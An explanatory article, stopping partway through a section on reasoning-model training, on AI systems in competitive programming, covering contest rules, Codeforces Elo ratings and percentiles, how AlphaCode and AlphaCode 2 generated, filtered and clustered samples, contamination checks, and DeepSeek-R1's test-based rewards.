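# AI in competitive programming, from AlphaCode to general reasoning models

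## What is competitive programming, and how is human skill in it measured?

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write programs to solve well-defined problems under a time limit. An automatic judge runs each program and decides whether it is correct. The first programming competitions took place in the 1970s, and hundreds of thousands of people now take part. Many of them have a public skill rating, which makes the sport convenient for comparing AI systems with people.

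In February 2022 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaCode, which reached roughly the middle of the field in ten simulated contests (Li, Choi and colleagues, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). In July 2026 a system from OpenAI beat all the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an event for about a dozen of the world's best competitors (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). The human range, meaning the span of skill from an ordinary contest participant to the best human competitor, lies between those two results.

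### A contest problem, worked through

Li and colleagues reprint the problem Backspace from the contest site Codeforces. The input is two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* letter by letter but can press backspace in place of any letter. Backspace erases the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if the screen can end up showing *t*, and NO otherwise. For *s* = "ababa" and *t* = "ba", the answer is YES, because pressing backspace in place of the first and fourth letters leaves "ba". For the same *s* and *t* = "bb", the answer is NO. Each string can have up to 100,000 letters, and the program can use up to 2 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

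The obvious method is to try every combination of typing and erasing. Each letter of *s* offers two choices, so *n* letters give 2^n combinations. For fifty letters that is about 10^15, and a computer checking a billion combinations per second would need 13 days. A more careful programmer might fill in a table recording, for every *i* and *j*, whether the first *i* letters of *s* can produce the first *j* letters of *t*. For two strings of 100,000 letters, the table has 10 billion entries, which take 10 seconds to fill at a billion per second. Both programs are logically correct but fail because they are too slow.

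A passing program works backward, comparing the last letter of *s* with the last letter of *t*. If they match, it keeps the letter and moves one step left in both strings. If they differ, the last letter of *s* cannot stay, so the typist must have pressed backspace instead of typing it, which also erases the letter before it. The program then drops both letters from *s* and compares again. If it matches all of *t*, the answer is YES, since backspaces can clear whatever is left at the start of *s*. If *s* runs out first, the answer is NO.

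On "ababa" and "bb", the final *a* does not match *b*, so the program drops "ba" and is left with "aba". It drops "ba" again, which leaves a single *a*, and the answer is NO. Keeping a match is always safe because letters disappear in pairs. If a solution used an earlier copy of the matching letter, there is an even number of letters from that copy up to the later one, so backspaces can remove them all and keep the later copy instead. The program looks at each letter at most once, so even the largest input takes a small fraction of a second.

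The finished code is about twenty lines long. Most of the difficulty is in seeing that one should start from the end, and Codeforces rates this problem as only medium difficulty.

A problem statement comes with a few example tests, which contestants can run on their own machines. The judge uses a much larger set of hidden tests, with big inputs and special cases. The longest string in Backspace's examples has six letters, so the try-everything program would pass all of them but fail the hidden tests. The usual verdicts are Accepted, Wrong Answer and Time Limit Exceeded, and a contestant who fails may not learn why. Some problems have many valid answers, so the organisers must write a separate program to check them. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark built on Codeforces, found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed one.

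### Four contests

Anyone may enter a Codeforces round online. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, describe a typical round as having about five problems and lasting about two hours. Only complete solutions count, early solutions earn more points than late ones, and wrong submissions carry a small penalty. *When Elo Lies* (2026) points out that if two people solve the same number of problems, the one who was faster and made fewer failed attempts finishes higher. During a round, contestants see results only for a subset of the hidden tests, called pretests. Many rounds admit people by rating, with the hardest problems in Division 1. Contestants compete unsupervised at home or on a campus, whereas organisers of the other student contests search people at the door and cut them off from the internet.

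The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. Under IOI's *Regulations* (2024), a country can send up to four contestants, who must be no older than twenty and not studying for a degree half-time or more. Under the IOI 2026 contest rules, contestants compete for five hours on each of two days. Each day has three tasks worth 100 points each, so the maximum total score is 600.

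Contestants can earn partial credit because each task has subtasks, typically with different limits on the input. If Backspace had been an IOI task, one subtask might have capped the strings at 20 letters. The try-everything program would then have only about a million combinations to check, and it would earn some points. A program's score on a subtask is usually its worst score on any test in it, and the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the rules, one submission earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, another earns 0 and 40, and the contestant gets 70.

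The IOI does not penalize wrong submissions. Contestants can make up to 50 submissions per task and, until the last 15 minutes, at most one per minute. After each submission, they see their score on every subtask. For a subtask they haven't fully solved, they also see the number identifying one failed test and the kind of failure, but never the test itself.

About half the contestants at the IOI win a medal. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares as roughly the top twelfth for gold, the next sixth for silver and the next quarter for bronze. The cutoffs depend on how contestants did that year, so a raw IOI score means little without the year. The gold cutoff was 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, when the best human contestant scored 498.27.

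The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a yearly contest for university students in teams of three, and almost 60,000 students enter each cycle. At the World Finals, each team has five hours and a single computer. The 2025 finals had 12 problems, and a team got credit for a problem only if one submission passed every hidden test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, then by lowest penalty time. Each solved problem adds the minutes taken to solve it, counted from the start of the contest, plus 20 minutes for each wrong attempt. A problem solved after 90 minutes, following two wrong attempts, therefore adds 130 minutes. Wrong attempts on a problem that the team never solves add nothing. The top four teams receive gold medals, the next four silver and the next four bronze.

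The Japanese contest site AtCoder holds its World Tour Finals in Tokyo every year, in two divisions. Problems in the algorithmic division have exact answers, like those of the other three contests, and the 2026 final had five problems in seven hours. In the heuristic division, everyone gets one optimisation problem for which no perfect answer is within reach (a typical one would be planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans), and the best score wins. That final lasted ten hours in 2025 and two days in 2026. Contestants never reach a finished solution, so the format rewards hours of steady improvement.

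### The Elo formula and Codeforces ratings

Medals and places compare people within one event. Comparing across events takes a rating, and the one that AI developers quote most is the Codeforces rating. It adapts the Elo system from chess. If two contestants have ratings Ri and Rj, the probability that *i* finishes ahead of *j* is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A contestant rated 1600 has about a 9% chance against one rated 2000, because the difference of 400 makes the exponent 1, so P = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11. The chance is about 24% with a deficit of 200 points and 50% between equals. Only the difference matters, so a contestant rated 3000 has the same 9% chance against one rated 3400.

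A Codeforces round has thousands of contestants, unlike a chess game, which has two players. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015), by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, describes how the site rates them. The method first computes each contestant's expected place, which is one plus the sum of the other contestants' probabilities of finishing ahead. Before one Division 1 round in 2015, a contestant rated 3503 had an expected place of about 1.7, and one rated 3029 had an expected place of about 10.7.

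After the round, the system takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have made that mean the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway there. Suppose someone rated 1700 was expected to come 100th and came 25th. The geometric mean is √(100 × 25) = 50. If a contestant would need a rating of 1800 to be expected to come 50th, the new rating is 1750. A small correction then limits rating inflation.

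The rating that a single result would justify goes by the name of performance rating, and it can differ a good deal from the rating a person holds. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from AtCoder's heuristic contests, tabulates both for people who had entered at least five. Those rated between 400 and 500 had performed at 614 on average, while those rated between 1000 and 1100 had performed at 1045. On AtCoder's scale, then, people with few contests behind them tend to be better than their rating. AI "ratings" are usually averages of performance ratings, and at the low end this flatters a machine compared with a person who performs equally well. (AtCoder's numbers and those of Codeforces are also separate scales, and a 2000 on one is not a 2000 on the other.)

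Codeforces also rates its problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), another benchmark, explains that a contestant whose rating equals a problem's has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) puts the contestant's and problem's ratings into the Elo formula, as if the problem were an opponent. The problem Backspace is rated 1500, so a contestant rated 1100 should solve it about 9% of the time and one rated 1900 about 91% of the time.

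### Titles and the spread of human skill

Codeforces gives each band of ratings a title and a colour. The table combines the bands listed by Pan and colleagues with the distribution that *CodeElo* compiled from public user ratings in November 2024. The title for 4000 and above comes from cforces' *Rank*, part of the documentation for a software library for Codeforces data.

| Title | Rating | Rated people below this band, November 2024 |
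|---|---|---|
| Newbie | up to 1199 | – |
| Pupil | 1200–1399 | about 59% |
| Specialist | 1400–1599 | about 77% |
| Expert | 1600–1899 | about 90% |
| Candidate Master | 1900–2099 | about 97% |
| Master | 2100–2299 | between 98% and 99% |
| International Master | 2300–2399 | over 99% |
| Grandmaster | 2400–2599 | over 99% |
| International Grandmaster | 2600–2999 | over 99% |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000–3999 | over 99% |
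| Tourist | 4000 and above | over 99% |

The median rating was 1073, and the middle half of rated people fell within about 660 points, from 724 to 1382. The top 1% were much more spread out, covering about 1,850 points, from 2157 to the highest rating in the data, 4009. An AI system can therefore pass most rated humans with a modest gain in rating and still have most of the scale above it.

The Codeforces title for reaching a rating of 4000 is named after "tourist", the handle of Gennady Korotkevich, who in August 2024 became the first person to do so. MikeMirzayanov (2024) created the title immediately and asked users to vote on a more neutral name. On a Codeforces leaderboard from around May 2026, Benq led with 3792, tourist had fallen to sixth with 3470, and tenth place stood at 3345. The gap between first and tenth is large enough that, by the Elo formula, the leader should finish ahead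 of the tenth-placed contestant about 93% of the time.

On Codeforces, about 2,700 rating points separate the median rated human in late 2024 from the top-rated human in May 2026. The figure is approximate, partly because ratings are relative. They depend on who finished ahead of whom, so if the whole population improves, the same rating takes more skill.

### Percentiles of what?

Reports on AI systems often convert a rating into a percentile, since "better than 90% of competitors" is easier to understand than "1600". But people use "competitors" to mean at least three different groups.

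AlphaCode's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. Over ten simulated contests, it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants, ahead of about 46% of them. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1238, which put it ahead of 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. In the November 2024 table of *CodeElo*, which covers all human participants, the same rating falls between the 61st and 62nd percentiles. The almost three years between the last two comparisons may account for some of the difference.

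Li and colleagues suggest that the contest figure is lowest because stronger competitors enter more often. This means they make up a larger share of a contest's field than of all rated users, so the typical entrant is better than the typical rated user. In AlphaCode's ten contests, the median entrant was at or slightly above AlphaCode's level of 1238, well above the late-2024 median of 1073 for all rated users.

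Dropouts and beginners have a large influence on the bottom of the scale. Commenters on MikeMirzayanov's first post about ratings explain that new accounts collect bonus points over their first six contests, about 1,400 or 1,500 in total, and two of them report ratings of 423 and 443 after a single contest. In the *CodeElo* figures, the lowest 15% of people cluster in the same region, between about 350 and 480, before the ratings jump to 559. Many of these people probably entered once or twice and left, and counting them makes every weak AI system look better.

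OpenAI's report *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares its models with a leaderboard of active participants, on which a rating of 808 is at the 11th percentile. In the *CodeElo* table, the same rating is at about the 31st. The two scales nearly agree around 1258, at the 62nd and 63rd percentiles, but differ again at 1807, which is at the 93rd percentile on OpenAI's scale and just below the 96th on CodeElo's. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) puts 1600 in the top 11% of active participants and 2400 in the top 1%.

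Some authors compare a model with an even narrower group, the entrants in a single contest. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) adds a model to each contest's scoreboard as an extra team, ignores time penalties, and averages its position, from last (0) to first (1), over seven contests. The result depends on who entered. Countries select their IOI contestants, so someone in the middle of that field, where the bronze medals end, would rank far above the middle on Codeforces. None of these groups resembles programmers in general, most of whom never enter a contest.

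### Language models, samples and compute

The AI systems in this history are built on language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. To write, the computer picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Code is also text, so a model trained on enough code can continue a problem statement with a program that attempts to solve the problem.

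Because the picking is random, the same model given the same problem writes a different program each time. Each candidate program is called a sample. If 1% of a model's samples solve a problem, a single sample will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples is correct is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

An AI system that generates many programs must include a correct one among the few it submits. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that, in tests of OpenAI's o3 model, only 6 of 1,162 samples for one problem rated 2300 were correct. Ten submissions chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. The system ranked the samples with a learned scoring function, and its first submission passed. Contest penalties and submission limits, which discourage people from guessing, thus require an AI system to choose well among its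 own attempts.

Developers can use computation to train a model or to run it on a particular problem. Training compute adjusts the model's internal numbers beforehand, and every later answer benefits. Test-time compute produces more samples, or longer written reasoning before the answer. Ficek and colleagues measured the effect of both on the six problems of IOI 2025 with a fairly small model. When the model wrote one program per problem, extra training on contest problems raised its average score from 130 to 291 points. They then let the same trained model write up to 200 programs in each of five rounds, submitting ten per round and receiving the scores before the next. Its score rose to 468, above the gold threshold, within the same limit of 50 submissions per problem that human contestants have.

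A contest's time limit constrains people and AI systems differently. A student competing alone in a five-hour contest has five hours to think and works on the problems one at a time. An AI system can work on all of them at once, and with more hardware it can generate more samples in the same time.

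## How did AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 work, and how good were they?

In 2021, language models could write short functions but almost never solved a contest problem. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, gathered 10,000 problems from Codeforces and similar sites. The best model they tested solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none at competition level. OpenAI's Codex, a language model with extra training on public Python code, followed two months later. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested it on 164 short exercises, such as adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On the competition problems of APPS, it solved 0.02% with one sample and 3.2% with 1,000, counting a problem as solved if any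 sample was correct. When Chen and colleagues discarded the samples that failed the example tests in the problem statement and picked one of the rest, it was correct on 3.0% of the problems. The example tests were therefore almost always enough to find a correct program when the samples included one.

In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode applied the same idea with up to a million samples per problem. AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023. Both systems have since been superseded. In September 2025, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, which Google DeepMind (2025) equated with second place among the university teams.

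### Training on GitHub and CodeContests

Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to continue code by training on 715 gigabytes of public files in twelve programming languages from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The team built models of five sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model has an encoder, which reads the problem statement, and a decoder, which writes the program.

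A model with only pre-training writes fluent code but solves very few contest problems. The second stage, fine-tuning, continued training on CodeContests, a dataset that Li and colleagues assembled from Codeforces and older collections and then released. Its training set has 13,328 problems, with an average of more than 900 human submissions each, many of them wrong. Fine-tuning worked better after pre-training. Allowed 100,000 samples and ten submissions per problem, a one-billion-parameter model solved 10.5% of new problems without pre-training and 21.5% with it.

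Each training problem had a header giving its difficulty rating, topic tags such as "greedy", the programming language, and whether the submission that followed was correct. This let the model learn from wrong submissions without learning to write them, because at contest time the header always specified a correct solution.

Li and colleagues also changed what the training rewarded. Ordinary training raises the probability of every human solution in the data, however odd. A contestant needs only one solution that works. The team therefore used a method named GOLD, which multiplies the push toward each token *s* (a word or fragment of code) by the probability P(s) that the model already gives it:

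∇L = −Σ P(s) ∇log P(s)

Without the factor P(s), this is the ordinary formula. In practice, the factor was the square root of P(s), with a minimum of 0.05. A token with a probability of 0.81 under the model therefore has a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a weight of 0.05. As a result, the model learns mostly from approaches it can nearly write already.

A dataset for testing also needs good hidden tests, but Codeforces does not display its longest ones in full. When Li and colleagues checked 50 apparently solved problems by hand, 62% of the programs that had passed the copied tests were wrong. They made new tests by altering existing inputs, kept those on which 30 correct human programs agreed, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. The share of wrong programs fell to 4%, but many accepted programs were still too slow for a real contest, and 46% were either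 wrong or too slow. The largest model appeared to solve 31.6% of the hardest validation problems, rated 3200 to 3500, but only 7.8% of the easier ones rated 2400 to 2700. Li and colleagues attribute this to the slow programs and the small number of problems, only eight in the hardest group. Solve rates on CodeContests are useful for comparing versions of AlphaCode, but results from the Codeforces judge are better evidence of how good it was.

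### From a million samples to ten submissions

One of the harder problems AlphaCode solved, rated 1700, came from a Codeforces contest in December 2021. There are *n* towns in a circle, each home to one singer. Singer *i* visits every town in order, starting at home, and sings for *a*ᵢ minutes in the first town, 2*a*ᵢ in the second and so on, up to *na*ᵢ in the last. The input gives only *b*ᵢ, the total minutes of singing in town *i*. The program must find the *a*ᵢ or print NO if none fit.

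The solution takes two steps. Each singer performs for *a*ᵢ(1 + 2 + … + *n*) minutes in all, so dividing the sum of all the *b*ᵢ by *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives *S*, the sum of the *a*ᵢ. Then compare a town with the one before it. Every singer's concert is longer by that singer's own *a*, except for the singer who lives there, whose concert drops from *n* times *a*ᵢ to *a*ᵢ. Hence *b*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ₋₁ = *S* − *n*·*a*ᵢ, and

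*a*ᵢ = (*S* − *b*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ₋₁)/*n*

For three towns with 12, 16 and 14 minutes, *S* is 42/6 = 7. The first singer's value is (7 − 12 + 14)/3 = 3, and the other two are 1 and 3. The program prints NO if any value is not a positive whole number.

AlphaCode wrote half its samples in Python and half in C++, and it put a random difficulty rating and random tags in each header to make the samples differ. Li and colleagues print two of its programs for the singers problem, one in each language, and both use the formula above. The Python program's header had the tags "binary search" and "math" and a rating of 3100, which is far too high. Varying the random tags helped about as much as giving the true ones. With 1,024 samples, a smaller model solved 13.5% of problems with new random tags for every sample, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% with one random set for the whole problem.

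AlphaCode then filtered its samples by running each one on the problem's example tests. Li and colleagues report that, on average, 0.73% of a million samples from the largest model passed, or about 7,300 per problem. On problems that the model went on to solve, the average was 1.47%, or about 14,700. On about 8% of problems, none of the million samples passed.

Many survivors express the same idea in slightly different code, and ten submissions of one wrong idea would waste the whole allowance. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to invent test inputs. They ran up to 8,192 survivors on 50 of these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster. This works without knowing the correct outputs, and even an input that breaks the problem's rules can help to separate programs. AlphaCode then submitted one program from the largest cluster, one from the second largest,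 and so on. Going by size worked best, probably because correct programs all agree while wrong ones go wrong in different ways. (OpenAI later reused clustering for its system at the 2024 IOI.)

Li and colleagues simulated the contest that included the singers problem three times. In two runs, AlphaCode's first submission failed and its second passed, about an hour into the contest. In the other run, the first submission passed, but only after 110 minutes. By the Elo formula, a person with AlphaCode's overall rating of 1238 would solve a problem rated 1700 about 7% of the time.

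The model learned the structure of programs purely by training on existing code, without anyone programming in rules about code. In a *Science* commentary quoted by GeekWire, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist J. Zico Kolter called this perhaps the most surprising thing about the system.

### Ten Codeforces contests

For the main test, Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They submitted AlphaCode's programs after each contest had ended and worked out where it would have placed. Its results ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%, with an average of top 54.3%. They estimated its rating at 1238 by applying the Codeforces formula as though it had entered the contests in order. Una_Shem, who announced the result on Codeforces, put the rating at about 1300.

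Most of the problems AlphaCode solved were easy. Li and colleagues list every problem it solved in the three runs of the ten contests. It solved 19 different problems within ten submissions, and 15 of them were rated 1000 or lower. The one about singers was the hardest. Li and colleagues also mention a problem rated 1800, which AlphaCode solved after 91 wrong submissions in a run without the ten-submission limit. With no limit, its average placing improved to the top 48.8%, but it needed 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4.

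AlphaCode mostly solved the easiest problems but still placed near the middle, because many human entrants also solve only those, and the faster ones among them rank higher. In one contest, AlphaCode solved a single problem, rated 800, after two minutes and placed in the top 46.3%. If it had solved the same problem at the very end, it would have placed in the top 95.7%. Across all ten contests, its average ranking would have been in the top 48.4% with no time penalties and the top 77.2% with the maximum penalties.

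The simulation assumed that AlphaCode had 7,500 of Google's AI chips generating samples for the whole contest. "Level of the median competitor" fairly described its place on the scoreboard with that hardware. With far fewer chips, it would have taken longer to find the same programs and ranked lower.

When a problem accepts several answers, the example output may be an unusual one. Li and colleagues replaced it with the answer that most human programs gave, so that filtering would not remove good samples. This helped AlphaCode slightly, affecting about five of the problems it solved.

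DeepMind called AlphaCode "far from winning competitions" in its announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022). Mike Mirzayanov of Codeforces wrote there that he had been sceptical because even simple contest problems require inventing an algorithm. He compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor".

### What each part contributed

Li and colleagues added parts of the method one at a time to a one-billion-parameter model to see which mattered. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests validation problems solved with at most ten submissions, after filtering. Each row includes all the additions above it.

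| Addition | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 6.7 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| Predicting hidden words in the problem statement | 6.6 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Tempering, which keeps the model's guesses more varied | 7.7 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Tags and ratings in the header | 6.8 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| Learning from correct and incorrect submissions | 10.6 | 20.2 | 23.2 |
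| GOLD | 12.4 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Clustering | 12.2 | 24.1 | 28.4 |

The additions help at different scales. Learning from wrong submissions and GOLD improve the typical sample. Together they nearly double the solve rate at 1,000 samples but add less than two points at a million. Clustering has no effect at 1,000 samples and adds about four points at a million. About 0.6% of this model's samples pass the example tests, so 1,000 samples leave about six candidates, and AlphaCode can submit all six without needing clustering to choose among them.

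AlphaCode kept solving more problems as it generated more samples, but each gain took ten times as many samples as the last. Before clustering, the largest model solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. Clustering raised the million-sample figure to 34.2%. These gains depended on filtering. When Li and colleagues picked ten samples at random instead, generating more of them made no difference.

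Larger models also gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. Li and colleagues concluded that a better model could replace exponentially many samples, and AlphaCode 2's results later confirmed this.

The main criticism at the time was the number of samples AlphaCode needed. *A short comment on AlphaCode* argued that this number probably grows exponentially with the length of the program. If a 20-line program takes a million samples, a 200-line program, the length of a standard second-year assignment, might take 10^60. This calculation in effect gives each line an even chance of being right, since 2^20 is about a million. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, Aaronson passed on a similar remark from a colleague, but he was more impressed that AlphaCode could write such programs at all.

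### Did AlphaCode copy its solutions?

Contestants often publish their programs after a contest, so a model could score well by repeating them. To guard against this, Li and colleagues trained only on data that was public by 14 July 2021, and used only later problems for validation and testing. To check that splitting by date mattered, they submitted one human solution from each training problem to the validation problems. These solutions solved 4.1% of the validation problems when the dataset was split randomly, presumably because some problems are near-duplicates, and none when it was split by date.

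To test whether AlphaCode pasted together large pieces of old programs, Li and colleagues measured the longest stretch of text that each of 100 correct AlphaCode programs shared with the training data, and did the same for human programs. The lengths were similar, and the shared text was mostly routine code for reading the input, which human contestants also reuse. The team then checked 50 of AlphaCode's programs fragment by fragment and found no copied core logic. Searching for matching text would miss a familiar algorithm rewritten with new variable names, but human contestants also rely on familiar algorithms.

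Changing the problem statements gave more direct evidence that the generated code depended on their details. When a simplified problem asked for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list, 17.1% of a smaller model's samples were correct. When the statement asked for the smallest product instead, only 0.1% of the samples solved the original problem. A model that recognised the general type of problem and reproduced a stored answer would have kept solving the original problem.

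The same experiments showed that AlphaCode was weaker at finding the key idea than at writing the program. In a problem named Mocha and Math, a girl repeatedly combines numbers in a sequence to make the largest remaining number as small as possible. The solution is to combine all the numbers with bitwise AND, a standard operation. About 12% of the smaller model's samples solved the original problem, while about 55% solved a version that simply asked for that operation.

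### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that follows the same overall plan as AlphaCode but uses a much stronger model. The team started with Gemini Pro, one of Google's general language models. They fine-tuned it with GOLD on a larger version of CodeContests, with about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, and then briefly on a smaller, higher-quality dataset whose contents the report does not specify. They varied the training settings to produce a family of models, and drew an equal share of the samples from each to increase variety.

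AlphaCode 2 again generated up to a million samples per problem, but only in C++, because the team found that the model wrote better programs in C++ than in Python. About 5% of the samples passed the example tests, leaving an average of 50,000 candidates. Less than 1% of AlphaCode's samples had passed. The system clustered the candidates as before and kept the ten largest clusters.

AlphaCode 2's new step was reranking. Programs that agree on 50 inputs may still differ on a rare case or in speed, but AlphaCode had no way to tell which program in a cluster was best. The team fine-tuned a second copy of Gemini Pro to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely a program was to be correct. AlphaCode 2 then submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster.

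Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems within ten submissions, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. The company estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants on average, up from 46% for AlphaCode, and better than 99.5% in its two best contests.

The report also places AlphaCode 2 between the titles Expert and Candidate Master, which would mean a rating of about 1900, but that is probably too high. The Codeforces user Chilli found the accounts AlphaCode 2 had used to submit its programs and worked out its position on 11 of the 12 scoreboards. Chilli's count matched the report's figure of 43% of problems solved, but the average rating was about 1630. This lower rating fits better with the 85% figure, because in late 2024 a rating of 1600 was already above about 90%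 of all rated people, who are a weaker group than contest entrants. Also, 11 of the 12 contests were in Division 2, which leaves out many of the best competitors. Even so, 1630 is almost 400 points above AlphaCode's rating, and by the Elo formula AlphaCode 2 would finish ahead of AlphaCode about nine times in ten.

AlphaCode 2's speed still raised its estimated rating. In one contest, Chilli calculated a performance of 2196 for it, although people with ratings as low as 1640 had solved the same problems more slowly. Chilli also questioned the choice of contests, which were several months old and not consecutive. The organisers had declared one of them unrated halfway through, which probably led many people to stop trying.

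AlphaCode 2's most striking success was a problem rated 3200. It solved only four other problems rated above 1600, the hardest of them at 2200. Its solution to the 3200 problem closely resembled published solutions, and some Codeforces users suspected that the model had seen them in training. Rémi Leblond, who led the project, replied that the team had checked for this and had kept all the test problems out of the training data. He added that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on, a far higher share than in any of the test contests. That difference is good evidence against widespread leakage, but weaker evidence about a single problem. Neither AlphaCode system entered a live contest, which would have removed the doubt.

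### Better model or better search?

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the underlying models, presents AlphaCode 2 as a demonstration of what a strong model can do combined with search. The most useful evidence of how much the model and the search each contributed is that AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode with a million.

With 100 samples, the system does hardly any search. If 5% pass the example tests, about five programs remain, and the system can submit them all, so clustering and reranking have almost no effect. The gain at that point must come from the model that writes the programs.

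AlphaCode solved 25% of the problems with a million samples, and AlphaCode 2 solved the same share with about 100. With a million samples, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%. Switching from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2 at a million samples therefore added about 18 percentage points, roughly the same gain as increasing AlphaCode 2's samples from about 100 to a million.

Besides using Gemini, AlphaCode 2 had more and better fine-tuning data and a family of models. Google DeepMind credits Gemini with a large part of the improvement, but published no test that changed only the base model. It also did not report results without the scoring model, so how much reranking helped is unknown. Reranking only chooses among programs in the same cluster, so it cannot help when all ten clusters are wrong.

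The gain in efficiency also weakens the argument about exponential growth. If 100 samples are enough for a 20-line program, the same calculation gives 10^20 samples for a 200-line program instead of 10^60. Drawing that many is still impossible in practice, but the estimate fell by a factor of 10^40 in less than two years, with the basic method unchanged. The exponent depended on the model's quality, which was improving quickly.

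### Cost and the need for example tests

Li and colleagues reported that training AlphaCode and sampling from it took hundreds of petaFLOPS-days of computation. One petaFLOPS-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. Sampling accounted for a large share because every new problem required a new search. The team redesigned part of the model to make sampling about 13 times as fast. AlphaCode 2 could match its predecessor with far fewer samples, but its own best results still took a million samples per problem, and Google DeepMind called it "too costly to operate at scale".

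Both systems also depended on someone supplying example inputs with correct outputs. *A short comment on AlphaCode* pointed out that contest problems always come with these, but most programming tasks do not. Even in contests, some examples are too weak to expose a wrong program. AlphaCode 2 made many attempts at one problem rated only 1200 but never solved it, and Chilli suspected that the problem's example tests were uninformative. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the system relied heavily on filtering out obviously bad programs. When people specified additional properties that a correct program must have, AlphaCode 2 rose above the 90th percentile.

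## What changed when models were trained to reason?

AlphaCode 2 wrote each program in one go, and most of them were wrong. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it can plan, notice a mistake and start again. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 earned a rating of 1673 in simulated Codeforces contests, compared with 808 for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model without this training. A Codeforces user had estimated AlphaCode 2's rating at about 1630, based on different contests. Unlike AlphaCode 2, o1 was a general model and did not have a system built around it for contests.

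OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. This kind of training is easiest to understand from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail.

### Rewarding programs that pass the tests

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For earlier chatbots, the score usually came from a second model trained to predict what people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes the score from an automatic check instead. *SmolTulu* (2024) credits this method to work by Lambert and colleagues in the same year. For code, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the usual reward as pass or fail on a set of tests.

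DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter language model trained only to continue text. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For a contest problem, the answer was a program, which software compiled and ran on the tests. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and adherence to the format equally, but did not score the reasoning itself.

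This first model, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate. Human solutions tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them, and DeepSeek suspected that copying such solutions would limit what the model could discover.

The reward is only as accurate as the tests, and DeepSeek, like AlphaCode's developers, had to make its own. For 7,655 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, it had an older model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones meant to expose slow solutions. DeepSeek then ran human submissions on these inputs, threw out tests that correct submissions failed, and kept tests that caught incorrect ones. In Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results, the team submitted to Codeforces seven R1 programs that had passed all the publicly visible tests. All seven failed, though training on the visible tests alone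 would have rewarded them.

### From pass and fail to a learning signal

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem 16 times and compares the attempts with one another. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, the attempt's "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

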